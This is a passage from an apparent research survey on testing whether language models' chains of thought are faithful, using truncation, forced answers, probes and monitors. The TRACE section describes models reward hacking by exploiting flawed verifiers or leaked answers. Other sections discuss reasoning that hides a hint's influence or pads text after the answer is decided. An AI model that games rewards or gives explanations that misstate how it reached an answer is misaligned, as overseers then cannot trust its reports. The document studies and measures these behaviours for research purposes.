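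On addition problems, Dalton found a large difference between when models first answered correctly and when their answers stayed correct. The models were often right from the question alone but did worse when given part of a chain of thought, and their answers usually became correct for good only near the end. Dalton concludes that an early correct answer shows only that the information is available, and that the model may not have settled on it. Partial working may also confuse a model that could have added the numbers directly, in which case the test itself partly causes the late switch.

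Scalena and colleagues avoid some of this noise by tracking the probability of the final answer. Their "commitment boundary" is the step after which that probability is essentially fixed. They often saw a model make a moderately confident guess partway through the chain and revise it later, which is a good reason not to rely on the first point where the partial answer matches the final one. The last point where the answer changes is a safer measure for claims about post-hoc reasoning, provided the researcher also reports how often the answer changed before then.

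### TRACE

Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation (TRACE) tests whether the early answer would pass a check, rather than whether it matches the full answer. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* to detect reward hacking. In reinforcement learning, a program called a verifier typically checks a model's output and rewards it if it passes. A model hacks the reward when it passes by exploiting a flaw in the task or the verifier. Its chain of thought may still look like an honest solution.

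Wang and colleagues reasoned that exploiting a flaw usually takes less work than solving the problem, so a cheating model should be able to pass after very little of its reasoning. They cut each chain at several percentages of its length, force answers at each cut, and compute

TRACE = area under *R*(*f*)

where *R*(*f*) is the average reward of the forced answers at *f*. For maths, they sample five answers at each cut and count the share that pass. For programming, they take one answer and normally count the share of test cases it passes. A high score means that the model could pass early, so TRACE runs in the opposite direction to the AOC.

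Scoring partial answers by reward catches some cheating that the match rate would miss. In one of Wang and colleagues' training setups, the verifier accepted the correct answer or any negative number. If a model answers −12 when cut off early and −48 at the end, the answers don't match, but the verifier rewards both. In another setup, the prompt contained the correct answer disguised as a problem number. To find out which responses depended on it, they swapped in a wrong number and checked whether the model then failed. This gave them independent evidence of how the model got its answer, which tests of faithfulness usually lack.

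They compared TRACE with a larger model that read the full chains of thought and looked for signs of cheating. Both were scored by F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and falls when a detector misses cheating or raises false alarms. In tests on a 3-billion-parameter model trained with leaked answers, TRACE scored nearly 1.0 on maths and about 0.6 on programming. The larger model scored about 0.7 on maths and less than 0.1 on programming.

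TRACE needs a threshold because a model can also answer early when a question is easy. Wang and colleagues use the same model's average score before reinforcement learning, when they assume the model does not cheat. Scores stayed flat for models they trained without loopholes, which supports this choice. But a model that learned to do more of its reasoning without writing it out would also score higher after training, and the score can't distinguish that from cheating. TRACE also needs a chain of thought to cut, so Wang and colleagues had to leave out one small model that learned to answer without one.

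Scores also depend on where the cuts begin. *Context-Masked Truncated Reasoning Audits for Answer-Key Dependence in LLM Tutors* (Shen, Shang and colleagues, 2026) adapts TRACE to check for correct answers at 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the text. The trapezoid rule gives a score of 0.90 when the answer is correct at every checkpoint, because the area starts at 10%, and 0.125 when it is correct only with the full text. The curve can also fall, because each forced answer is a fresh attempt and an arithmetic slip later in the text can spoil an answer that the model gave correctly from a shorter prefix. The same area can therefore come from an answer that becomes correct halfway through and stays correct, or from one that is correct at some checkpoints and wrong at later ones.

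### Comparing the model with an outside reader

If a chain of thought states its conclusion in the first sentence and then explains it, a reader learns the answer as soon as the model reaches it, so the early answer doesn't make the text misleading. Boppana and colleagues therefore compare the model's answer at each point with what a reader could tell from the text so far. They call the reasoning performative when the model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing without revealing it.

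They use two methods to estimate what information the model has about its final answer: the forced answer and a probe, which is a small classifier trained to predict the final answer from the model's activations. A monitor, here Gemini 2.5 Flash, serves as the outside reader. It sees the text up to the same point and either names the option that the model appears to have chosen or replies "N/A". Allowing that reply discourages the monitor from working out the answer itself. Each of the three scores a point when it predicts the model's final answer.

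The performativity rate compares how quickly these predictions improve. Boppana and colleagues fit a smooth curve (a quadratic) to each method's accuracy, take the slopes in bins that each cover 5% of the chain, and average the differences:

performativity rate = average over bins of | slope of probe or forced answer − slope of monitor |

Suppose forced answers predict the final answer 90% of the time at the start and 100% at the end, while the monitor climbs from 20% to 100%. If both curves are straight lines, their slopes are 0.10 and 0.80, and the rate is the difference, 0.70. The rate is high because forced answers usually match the final answer from the start, while the monitor can predict it reliably only later. If both had climbed from 20% to 100% together, the rate would be zero, which Boppana and colleagues interpret as genuine reasoning. With the probe, DeepSeek-R1's rate was 0.417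 on general exam questions and 0.012 on graduate-level science.

In the first case, the rate equals the initial gap between the two accuracies, 0.90 − 0.20, as it does whenever the monitor starts behind and steadily closes the whole gap. But if the forced answers were right 90% of the time throughout and the monitor stayed at 40%, both slopes would be zero, and so would the rate. The text would obscure the answer throughout, yet get the same score as genuine reasoning. Reports should therefore include the gap alongside the rate.

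The rate also depends on the monitor. An "N/A" never matches the final answer, so a monitor that gives it more readily starts with lower accuracy and makes the same text look more performative. A monitor that solves easy questions itself, against its instructions, makes the text look less performative.

### Whether the answer-change rate is accuracy in disguise

Bentham and colleagues raised the most serious objection to these measures when they repeated Lanham and colleagues' comparison of model sizes. They tested three families of open models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters: Llama 2, FLAN-T5 (with the related FLAN-UL2), and Pythia models tuned on human preferences. They used the same eight multiple-choice tasks and basic measure, the match rate at the empty prefix, which they call unfaithfulness.

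The smallest Pythia model mostly chose the same letter regardless of the question, so it gave the same answer with and without a chain of thought on 99.6% of the algebra word problems. On this measure, its reasoning is almost perfectly post-hoc. But it got only 25% of the problems right, and when Bentham and colleagues changed the order of the options between the two attempts, its two answers matched only 24% of the time. On another task, where the correct option was always A, the same model scored 100% without reasoning, but 26% after they shuffled the options.

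To correct for this, they measured how often each model picks the same letter when it answers twice without a chain of thought, with the options in a different order the second time. Calling this rate *S*, their normalised measure is

normalised unfaithfulness = *M*(0) / *S*

After this correction, a model's accuracy explained most of the variation in unfaithfulness (*R*² = 0.74, where 1 means a straight line fits perfectly), compared with almost none before it (*R*² = 0.025). More accurate models looked less faithful. Bentham and colleagues conclude that the measure may largely reflect accuracy, and they caution against using it to assess faithfulness.

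Dividing by *S* may itself produce part of this correlation. A capable model chooses an option by its content, so after a shuffle it picks the same letter only when its preferred option lands in the same place, which happens about a quarter of the time with four options. Its *S* is therefore low, and dividing by *S* can multiply its score by up to four. A model that always picks A has an *S* of 1, so its score doesn't change.

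Bentham and colleagues also tried a version without the division. They put the options in a different order for the two attempts and counted how often the model chose the same answer, whatever its letter. The correlation with accuracy was even stronger (*R*² = 0.862). They preferred the normalised measure because the second version changes two things at once, the order of the options and the presence of a chain of thought. Their results on a set of difficult school science questions show how much the order matters:

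| Model | Accuracy with a chain of thought | Same answer, same order | Same answer, different order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 24% | 99.6% | 23.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 58% | 66.6% | 52.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 67% | 70.9% | 62.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | 77% | 76.4% | 75.2% |

Of the models tested, the smallest appears to depend least on its reasoning when the options stay in the same order, but its answers appear to change the most when the order changes. At 24% accuracy, though, it does no better than guessing in either case.

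The match rate is unavoidably linked to accuracy, because two correct answers to the same question always match. If a model is right on a share *p* of the questions without a chain of thought and on a share *q* with one, its match rate at the empty prefix is at least *p* + *q* − 1. Llama 2 70B was right on about 92% of an easier set of science questions both ways, so its answers had to match on at least 84% of them, and its answer-change rate could not have been higher than 16%. The actual match rate was 92%. The same limit applies at every other checkpoint, and therefore to the AOC.

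Lanham and colleagues could reply that the measure is working as intended, since they set out to detect when a model doesn't need its chain of thought to answer. This is a fair defence of the answer-change rate as a measure of dependence on the text, once chance matches and the model's preference for certain answer letters are accounted for. But low dependence doesn't establish that the text is unfaithful. Bentham and colleagues suggest that a more capable model may have stored in its weights the same information that a chain of thought would spell out. Its explanation could then describe the right steps even though the model no longer needs to write them down.

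Their experiments tested only the empty prefix. They also could not test Lanham and colleagues' models, which were never public, so they don't know whether those models were biased towards particular answer letters.

When two models differ in ability, a difference in their answer-change rates or AOCs is therefore weak evidence that one model's explanations are more faithful. A fairer comparison would shuffle the options, report accuracy with and without the chain of thought, and use questions that both models answer about equally well without it. Even that would only show which model's answers depend more on its chain of thought.

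## What the test finds across tasks and models

Lanham and colleagues ran their tests in 2023 on a 175-billion-parameter chat model that Anthropic had tuned with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the responses that people prefer. It was not a reasoning model and wrote short chains of thought, so its scores are now mainly of historical interest. But how much its answers depended on the chain of thought varied greatly from task to task, and later experiments on reasoning models have found the same.

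### Eight multiple-choice tasks

The table gives the area over the curve (AOC) for each task, with the model's accuracy before and after it was allowed to reason.

| Task | Kind of question | AOC | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | algebra word problems | 0.44 | 28% | 43% | 15.3 |
| LogiQA | logic, from a civil service exam | 0.26 | 42% | 43% | 1.0 |
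| MMLU | exam questions in 57 subjects | 0.12 | 68% | 71% | 3.8 |
| HellaSwag | choosing how a text continues | 0.12 | 71% | 66% | −4.7 |
| TruthfulQA | common misconceptions | 0.11 | 59% | 63% | 4.4 |
| OpenBookQA | elementary science | 0.07 | 82% | 84% | 2.7 |
| ARC Challenge | harder school science | 0.05 | 88% | 90% | 2.3 |
| ARC Easy | easier school science | 0.02 | 96% | 96% | 0.8 |

On OpenBookQA and the two ARC sets, the chain of thought changed the model's answer less than 10% of the time. On the algebra problems, it changed the answer more than 60% of the time, and answers forced partway through the reasoning rarely matched the final answer until the last two sentences.

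Lanham and colleagues found little relation between a task's AOC and how much reasoning helps on that task. The correlation across all eight tasks is 0.72 (1 would be a perfect straight line), but it drops to −0.10 without the algebra problems.

This happens because the AOC counts every change of answer, whether or not it improves accuracy. On the logic questions, reasoning raised accuracy by only one point, yet the answers depended on the reasoning text more than on any other task except algebra. On HellaSwag, reasoning lowered accuracy, but the AOC was as high as on MMLU.

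The AOC correlates much more strongly with the model's accuracy *without* reasoning (−0.94). Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because high accuracy limits how often the answer can change.

Lanham and colleagues suggest that the model relied on its written reasoning for algebra and logic because it could not do these tasks well without it. They also consider another explanation, that both tasks call for deduction, so the conclusion follows more visibly from the written steps. If only the kind of task mattered, models of different sizes should depend on their written reasoning about equally.

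### Model size and the difficulty of sums

Lanham and colleagues compared the answers that similar models of different sizes gave with and without a chain of thought. The 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter one on seven of the eight tasks. On every task except algebra and logic, it also changed its answer more often than any smaller model did.

Models in the middle of the size range usually depended most on the text of their reasoning. Lanham and colleagues suspect that models below 13 billion parameters were not yet capable enough to use a chain of thought, since reasoning raised their accuracy little or not at all. The largest model often did not need it. But Bentham and colleagues objected that such comparisons may largely measure accuracy.

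Lanham and colleagues used addition problems to control difficulty directly. Each problem had 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers of two or three digits, and the model had to write out the sum. At any given difficulty, larger models more often gave the same answer with and without reasoning. At any given size, models did so more often on easier sums. These problems weren't multiple choice, so a small model's habit of picking the same letter can't explain the result. However, how often the two answers match is still linked to accuracy.

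Lanham and colleagues conclude that people who need faithful explanations may have to choose a less capable model, especially for easy tasks. This trade-off seems doubtful, because that model's answers would depend more on its explanations but would also be wrong more often.

### Splitting a question into parts

Another option is to keep the model and change how it reasons. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, using a model built on the same base as Claude 1.3, an early Anthropic chatbot. They used 1,200 questions from four sets. One question asks whether the bands LostAlone and Guster had the same number of members.

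In ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes its reasoning as a single text. In *chain-of-thought decomposition*, that text is a list of simpler questions and their answers. In *factored decomposition*, the model first writes the simpler questions, such as how many members the band Guster had, and then answers each one in a fresh prompt that leaves out the original question. Some questions build on earlier answers, so the model may go through several rounds before it receives all the questions and answers together and gives its final answer.

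| Way of answering | Accuracy | Sensitivity to truncation |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt, no reasoning | 79.7% | not applicable |
| Chain of thought | 86.0% | 10.8 |
| Chain-of-thought decomposition | 85.6% | 11.7 |
| Factored decomposition | 81.8% | 20.5 |

Sensitivity to truncation is measured as the area over the curve, on a scale of 0 to 100. Writing the reasoning as questions and answers hardly changed this score, but answering the parts in isolation nearly doubled it. Radhakrishnan and colleagues had expected isolation to help, since a model that isn't given the original question has less opportunity to slant a partial answer towards a predetermined conclusion. They note that the model can still ignore the partial answers at the final step.

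Comparing factored decomposition with ordinary reasoning is sounder than comparing models of different sizes, because the same model answers the same questions. But factored decomposition raised accuracy only a third as much as ordinary reasoning did. On OpenBookQA it scored 85.7%, below the model's 88.0% without any reasoning. Some of the model's extra dependence on the reasoning text therefore came from following partial answers that misled it.

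### Instruction-tuned, reasoning and distilled models

None of these early experiments included a model trained to reason at length. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared eight open models of three kinds. The instruction-tuned models had learned from example responses and human feedback. The reasoning models, Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B, had also learned through reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought. The distilled models had learned to reason by imitating the output of DeepSeek-R1. All eight answered multiple-choice questions, mostly on common sense and analytical reasoning, where earlier work had found that chains of thought help little.

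The distilled models changed their initial answer after reasoning in 65% of cases, compared with 25% for the instruction-tuned models and 24% for the reasoning models. Reinforcement learning on long chains of thought therefore did not by itself make models depend more on what they wrote. The reasoning models corrected wrong answers more often than the instruction-tuned models, though both changed their answers about equally often.

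The 65% is lower than the rate that guessing would produce. A model that picks an answer at random before it reasons will change it on about 75% of four-option questions, however it reaches the final one. Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that the distilled models started out much less certain than the others. Their high rate of changed answers may therefore reflect how badly they answer without reasoning, as well as how closely they follow their reasoning. The instruction-tuned models often ended up just as accurate without changing their answers much.

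Lewis-Lim and colleagues also tracked the probability of the final answer from step to step. In the instruction-tuned models it usually stayed flat, except on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Qwen3-32B behaved similarly. In QwQ-32B the probability moved more, even when the answer stayed the same. In the distilled models it rose, often sharply and often at the last step. Lewis-Lim and colleagues take this as a sign that the model needed the entire chain, but the model may only be copying an answer stated in the last step.

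They tentatively attribute the difference to training. The distilled models learned from worked procedures and had no further training on human preferences, so they were under less pressure to write reasoning that people like. Their chains of thought may therefore serve mainly to work out the answer.

In a further experiment, Lewis-Lim and colleagues added a cue to the prompt, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and studied cases where the model switched to the suggested answer. In two of the distilled models, chains that never acknowledged the cue still led the model towards the suggested answer as they went on. In the reasoning models, confidence in that answer was high from the start and the chain hardly changed it, even when the model openly wrote that the cue had decided its answer.

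### Exam recall and graduate-level science

Boppana and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B, which are both much larger than any model in that comparison. They took their questions from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU that mostly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond, a hard subset of GPQA whose questions tend to need several steps. The table gives the performativity rates. A rate near zero suggests genuine reasoning.

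| Model and questions | Rate using the probe | Rate using forced answers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

On the exam questions, the probe and the forced answers predicted the final choice well from the beginning, long before the monitor reading the text could. On the science questions, all three methods predicted poorly at first and improved gradually. This contrast is stark for DeepSeek-R1 and much weaker for GPT-OSS, though GPT-OSS's rate on graduate-level science is still about half its rate on the exam questions. Boppana and colleagues trained the probe on exam questions, and it transferred less well to science for GPT-OSS than for DeepSeek-R1. That can't be the whole explanation, because forced answers don't use a probe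 and give a similar result.

When DeepSeek-R1 answered a question about the term "New World Order", the probe gave its eventual answer a probability above 90% from the first step. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times. In 215 of 522 exam responses (41%), the probe gave the final answer a probability of at least 90% throughout.

Smaller models took longer to settle on an answer. Boppana and colleagues ran the exam questions through four models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Averaged over all positions in the text, the probe predicted the final answer 55% of the time for the smallest model, 73% for the 32-billion-parameter model and 88% for DeepSeek-R1 itself. The models from 7 to 32 billion parameters had broadly similar curves, so the trend with size is not smooth. The comparison with DeepSeek-R1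 also mixes the effects of size and training, since the smaller models learned by imitation and DeepSeek-R1 did not.

Forced answers were less reliable than the probe for these smaller models. In the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, forced answers became worse at predicting the final answer during the second half of the reasoning. Boppana and colleagues suggest that the models may have been answering from whatever calculation was in progress. A late dip in the match-rate curve therefore does not necessarily mean that the model revised its conclusion.

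### When the text reports a change of mind

Reasoning models often write "wait" or "actually" and appear to reconsider. If they did this just as often when their confidence in the answer was high throughout, readers could learn nothing from it. Boppana and colleagues used another language model to label each step in the exam responses where the reasoning model backtracked, reconsidered or reported a sudden realisation.

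When the probe was confident throughout a DeepSeek-R1 response, 2.0% of steps did one of these things, compared with 4.5% in the model's other responses. For GPT-OSS the figures were 5.3% and 9.6%. An apparent change of mind is therefore some evidence of real uncertainty, but weaker evidence than the abstract implies. According to the abstract, such moments occur "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe shows large shifts, but confident responses contain them at about half the rate of the others.

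DeepSeek-R1 appears to have genuinely changed its answer to a question about Python 3. It first favoured an answer that would be right in Python 2, and its confidence climbed to 90%. At step 38 it identified the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe switched to a new answer.

The timing is not usually this neat. On the exam questions, DeepSeek-R1 was twice as likely to reconsider within ten steps of a large shift in the probe's output as in stretches with no shift. This did not hold on GPQA-Diamond, and the results changed substantially when Boppana and colleagues altered the window length or the threshold for a large shift. Readers may be able to tell from the words that a response involved some doubt, but they cannot reliably tell when the model resolved it.

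### How much text follows the last change

Forcing a model to answer after every sentence of its reasoning shows how much it goes on to write once its answer stops changing. Datta, Zhao and colleagues measured this in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) for several Qwen3 models and for GPT-OSS 20B, which can run at different levels of reasoning effort. They used multiple-choice and maths questions, as well as two tasks common in AI agents: writing a search query and choosing a tool from a list. They counted two search queries as the same answer if a separate model judged their meanings close enough.

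Their headline result is for Qwen3-4B, the smallest model. Its answer changed on only 32% of queries, and it wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change. These averages combine very different tasks:

| Task | Answer never changed, Qwen3-4B | Answer never changed, GPT-OSS 20B at high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 58.6% | 56.1% |
| Maths with a numerical answer | 19.4% | 9.9% |
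| Writing a search query | 53.5% | 74.7% |
| Choosing a tool | 97.7% | 87.3% |

The overall figure is striking largely because of the tool task, where the answer almost never changed. On maths, Qwen3-4B changed its answer at least once in four out of five chains.

The headline figures also appear to come from smoothed data. Datta and colleagues noticed that forced answers often flip to another option for a step or two and then flip back, so they also computed results that ignore a new answer unless it persists. On maths, this smoothing cut the average number of changes for Qwen3-4B from about seven to fewer than two. It also moves the last change earlier, so more tokens come after it. In the unsmoothed data, the average number of tokens after the last change, over the four tasks, is about 550 rather than 760.

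The 760-token average seems to leave out chains in which the answer never changed. Under the paper's formula, all the text in these chains would count as coming after the last change. Yet the reported share for the tool task is only 41%, even though 98% of its chains had no change. If these chains were left out, the average covers only the minority of chains in which reasoning changed the answer, and it understates how much text follows the final answer across all chains. The tool task's contribution to the average would also rest on only about a dozen chains.

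In several families of reasoning models, the commitment boundary that Scalena and colleagues identified likewise often came well before the reasoning ended.

### What stopping early saves

If the rest of a chain of thought makes no difference to the answer, a model should be able to skip it and lose little accuracy. Boppana and colleagues tested this by ending DeepSeek-R1's reasoning as soon as their probe was sufficiently confident, then using the probe's prediction as the answer. On MMLU-Redux, a 95% confidence threshold saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the model's original accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, an 80% threshold saved 50% of the tokens and also kept 97% of the accuracy. Their abstract reports savings of up to 80% on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA-Diamond at similar accuracy, so the savings depend heavily on the threshold. Either way, they could cut a good part of the reasoning with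 little loss of accuracy, even on the questions where it looked most genuine.

Datta and colleagues trained a probe to recognise when Qwen3-4B's answer had settled. Stopping the reasoning when the probe detected this saved about 500 tokens per question and lowered accuracy by up to 2 points, on both multiple choice and maths. Saving more tokens lowered accuracy further. They write that using a probe trained on all the tasks to save 1,000 tokens lowered maths accuracy by roughly 4 points, but their detailed results show a loss of 19 points for the same saving.

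These experiments show that much of the text is unnecessary for getting the answer right, but a reader may still need the later steps to check a solution that the model reached early.

### Training a model to stop after it has the answer

*Drop the Act* trains a model to write less after it can already give the correct answer, rather than stopping it from outside. Its method, ProFIL, uses forced answers from a copy of the model without this training to label performative steps, then trains a probe to detect them from the copy's activations. During reinforcement learning, the model writes eight responses to each problem. A correct response normally earns a reward, but under ProFIL it earns nothing if the probe classifies too much of it as performative.

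The probe's input is always the untrained copy's activations as it processes the new text. Neither the probe nor the copy changes during training, so the model can't avoid detection just by altering its own activations.

The paper reports reductions of 11% to 100% in performative reasoning across four sets of tasks, but the percentages are misleading. The 100% reduction was on school maths, where 3 of 500 responses counted as performative before ProFIL and none did afterwards. On MMLU-Redux, the number fell from 8 to 4. On a tool-use task with only 68 examples, the reduction was 11%, well within the margin of error.

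The strongest evidence comes from programming problems, where the share fell from 27% (about 35 of 131 responses) to 8% (about 10). A separate language model that never saw the probe's scores judged 73% of responses faithful after ProFIL, compared with 49% without it. But when another judge compared responses in pairs, it found the ordinary model's response more padded in only 57% of cases.

A version that penalised long responses produced the shortest chains of thought on the same problems but a higher performative share, 37%. The model seems to have cut some of the reasoning it needed to reach an answer rather than the padding. In the ordinary model, padded responses often started again under a heading such as "Approach" or "Solution" after the problem was solved. These restarts disappeared under ProFIL.

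It is less clear whether this reduced the model's accuracy. After training, the ProFIL model solved 18.3% of the programming problems, compared with 21.4% for the ordinary one, although it had reached a higher peak during training. The difference is only about four problems, and each version was trained only once, so chance could account for it.

The measure also treats a response that never yields a correct forced answer as having no performative steps, so a model could improve its score by failing more often. Four extra failures would be too few to explain a drop from 35 to 10, but the same rule weakens another finding in the paper. The most performative third of responses was correct about 33% of the time, and the least performative third only 9%. *Drop the Act* interprets this as a model performing confidence once it knows the solution, but the labeling rule itself creates some of the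 association.

### What predicts an early answer

The best predictor of how often cutting the reasoning short changes a model's answers is how well the model can answer without reasoning. This explains most of the variation across Lanham and colleagues' eight tasks, and it fits the results from Datta and colleagues. Without any reasoning, Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell by about 15 points on multiple choice and 60 on maths, and its answers changed far more often on maths when its reasoning was cut short.

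A model can also settle early on an answer that is wrong. Datta and colleagues tested a model on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and it was right only 5% of the time. Its forced answer still never changed in 39% of chains. The model may have been confidently mistaken from the start, or it may have had a default guess that the reasoning never displaced. Difficulty alone therefore doesn't guarantee that an answer depends on the explanation, since the reasoning has to give the model something it can use.

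Models tend to reach their answers early on questions that call for recall and late on questions that need a long derivation. Boppana and colleagues give this as the likely reason for the gap between MMLU-Redux and GPQA-Diamond, but GPQA-Diamond is also harder, so their comparison cannot separate the two causes. Lanham and colleagues' addition problems come closer to separating them. These problems need no obscure facts, and the models relied more on their written reasoning as the number of steps grew. A cleaner test would compare hard questions about obscure facts with long but easy calculations, using a model that answers both equally well without written reasoning.

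Training also affects the results, and not only by changing a model's ability. Lewis-Lim and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter models behaved differently depending on whether they had learned to reason by imitation or by reinforcement learning. In Dalton's experiment with swapped chains, reinforcement learning had improved the text more than the models' ability to use it, which suggests one reason to be careful with such comparisons. If training also changes where in the text the result first appears, forced answers will become correct earlier or later even though the model uses its reasoning as before.

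The length of an explanation is a poor guide to how much the answer depends on it. When Datta and colleagues raised GPT-OSS 20B's reasoning effort from medium to high on multiple-choice questions, the share of answers that never changed during the chain rose only from 50% to 56%. In the chains where the answer did change, the text after the last change grew from 284 tokens to 584.

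## What an early or a late answer can and cannot show

A chain-of-thought explanation can be faithful even if the model already gives its final answer when the chain has barely begun, and it can be unfaithful even if the answer arrives only near the end.

| | Faithful explanation | Unfaithful explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Early answer | Asked for the capital of Australia, a model recalls that it is Canberra. It writes that it remembers this and answers "Canberra". | A misleading hint in the prompt makes a model change its answer. Its chain of thought stays almost the same and never mentions the hint. |
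| Late answer | A model adds 252 and 175 in written steps. Researchers change one of its sums from 422 to 822. The model adds the remaining 5 and answers 827. | The prompt includes a professor's supposed opinion. A chain of thought that never mentions the professor gradually leads the model to the professor's answer. |

The Canberra case is hypothetical. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes the misleading hint as a typical failure. The hint barely changes the reasoning, so the model would probably have given the hinted answer before writing any of it. The sum comes from an experiment at Brown University by Kang, Musker and colleagues (*Schrödinger’s CoT*, 2026). The model could not have reached 827 from the question alone, so the answer must have come from the written steps, as the text indicates. The professor's opinion is the cue that Lewis-Lim and colleagues used, and two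 of their distilled models behaved this way.

Cutting the text short can show whether the answer depends on the text after the cut. It can therefore distinguish the two rows of the table, but not the two columns, because it doesn't test whether the text accurately describes the process that produced the answer.

Some papers still treat dependence on the reasoning as equivalent to faithfulness. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) scores a chain of thought as faithful if removing it changes the model's answer, and as unfaithful otherwise. By this rule, the Canberra explanation is unfaithful, and the one that conceals the professor's influence can count as faithful. The paper concedes that the test measures only whether the reasoning was necessary. *CASE* (2026), which tries to make models more faithful, also counts a higher early-answering score as greater faithfulness,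 although it defines the score as dependence on the complete text.

Distinguishing whether a model relies on its reasoning from whether it mentions a hint resolves some apparent contradictions. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) discusses one study in which models relied more on their reasoning in languages other than English, and another in which they almost never mentioned misleading hints. These results are compatible because a chain of thought can determine the answer without mentioning a hint.

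An early answer isn't good evidence that the text lags behind the model, because when a model settles on an answer early, the text may also state it early. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compared how often models were confident of their answer by the midpoint with how closely the text kept pace with that confidence. Across 56 pairings of models and benchmarks, the correlation was 0.048, which is practically zero.

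Suppose a chain of thought eliminates options B, C and D one by one, leaving A, but the model reliably answers A before writing any of this. This early answer shows that the model didn't need to write out the elimination to reach A, although it may have done the same elimination internally.

### When cutting the text does damage

A late answer can be a side effect of the cut, because a model can do worse with shortened reasoning than with none. *Broken Chains* (Su, Purushothaman and colleagues, 2026) measured how many tokens four large models used on maths problems, then limited them to between 10% and 70% of that number. DeepSeek-V3.2 got 17% of the problems right with half of its usual tokens, but 53% when told to answer without any reasoning. With a tenth of its usual tokens, Gemini 3 Flash got 17% right, compared with 67% without reasoning. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 got none right at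 that limit. Only Grok 4.1 coped well with tight limits, getting 83% right with a tenth of its usual tokens.

Su and colleagues suspect that unfinished reasoning misleads a model, for example by introducing a variable without working out its value. If so, a match-rate curve for DeepSeek-V3.2 could make the model appear to need the second half of its reasoning, even on problems it can solve without any reasoning.

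However, they limited how much the models could write, whereas a test of faithfulness cuts a finished chain. They also don't describe asking for an answer when the tokens ran out, so some of the failures may be responses that stopped before reaching an answer. The percentages are consistent with a set of only 30 problems, in which case 53% and 17% would be 16 and 5 correct answers.

In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) used a design closer to the faithfulness test. They let open models finish their reasoning on maths and programming problems, cut it at points between 10% and 90% of its length, and closed the thinking section. Accuracy generally rose as the models kept more of their reasoning. The trend was similar when they cut after whole sentences or after a fixed number of tokens. This is better evidence about truncation than *Broken Chains*,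 and it suggests that cutting a finished chain usually does less harm.

Average correctness can rise at later positions in the chain even if some chains get worse. In *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) cut recorded chains at random positions and sampled eight answers at each. Correctness sometimes fell at later positions by more than their model of random variation predicted. So if the answer at one position differs from the final answer, that doesn't show that the model had yet to find its final answer. It may have given that answer at an earlier position and then switched to another.

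They also found that some correct early answers came from prefixes with weaker supporting reasoning, so a correct forced answer doesn't mean the text so far justifies it.

### When the model keeps thinking

Some models keep reasoning after the cut, as *OS-Pruner* found. In *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026) used two methods for shortening chains of thought to choose where to insert the marker that ends a model's thinking. They then counted how often the model wrote the marker again, a sign that it had kept reasoning in the part of its output meant for the answer.

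The rates, averaged over five sets of problems, varied greatly between models. QwQ-32B wrote a second marker in 34% of responses with one method and 23% with the other. For a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the rates were 16% and 28%. Qwen3-14B and a smaller distilled model stayed below 3%.

Early cuts were the most likely to make the model write a second end-of-thinking marker. On competition maths, the 14-billion-parameter distilled model did this about 40% of the time when the cut removed more than nine tenths of its reasoning, rarely when the cut removed less than a fifth, and never when it had ended its thinking by itself. The text before the second marker often contained words such as "Wait", and it tended to be longer when the cut had removed more reasoning.

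When the answers match only because of this extra thinking, the model appears to have reached its answer earlier than it did. This error is most likely with the shortest prefixes, which researchers rely on most to detect post-hoc reasoning.

Results from Koh and colleagues suggest that the extra thinking affects the answers. They increased the model's attention to the inserted marker (the weight it gives that marker when producing later tokens). On the 99 competition problems where the distilled model had gone on thinking, the share of responses with a second marker fell from 100% to 19%, and accuracy fell from 92% to 80%. Accuracy rose slightly on the other 401 problems, so the change in attention doesn't seem harmful in itself, and some of the correct answers probably came from reasoning after the cut.

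Counting second markers will miss cases where a model keeps reasoning without writing one. An unusually long answer is another warning sign, since Wu and colleagues saw answers grow up to ten times longer when they closed the thinking early.

### Copying a stated answer

Chains of thought often end with a sentence such as "The answer is 24", which a model can copy without using the steps before it. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) shows how much this copying can distort a related test, in which researchers add errors to a chain of thought and check whether the answer changes.

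Garcia gave Qwen 2.5-3B, a small open model, worked solutions to school maths problems from GSM8K. Errors in the first or middle third of a solution did not change the model's accuracy, but errors in the last third severely reduced it. Garcia then removed the sentence that stated the answer and repeated the test.

| Worked solution | Accuracy without errors | Accuracy with errors in the last third |
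|---|---|---|
| With a final answer sentence | 97% | 21% |
| Without a final answer sentence | 96% | 92% |

The loss from errors in the last third fell from 76 points to 4. Someone who had run only the first version might have concluded that the model does its most important reasoning at the end.

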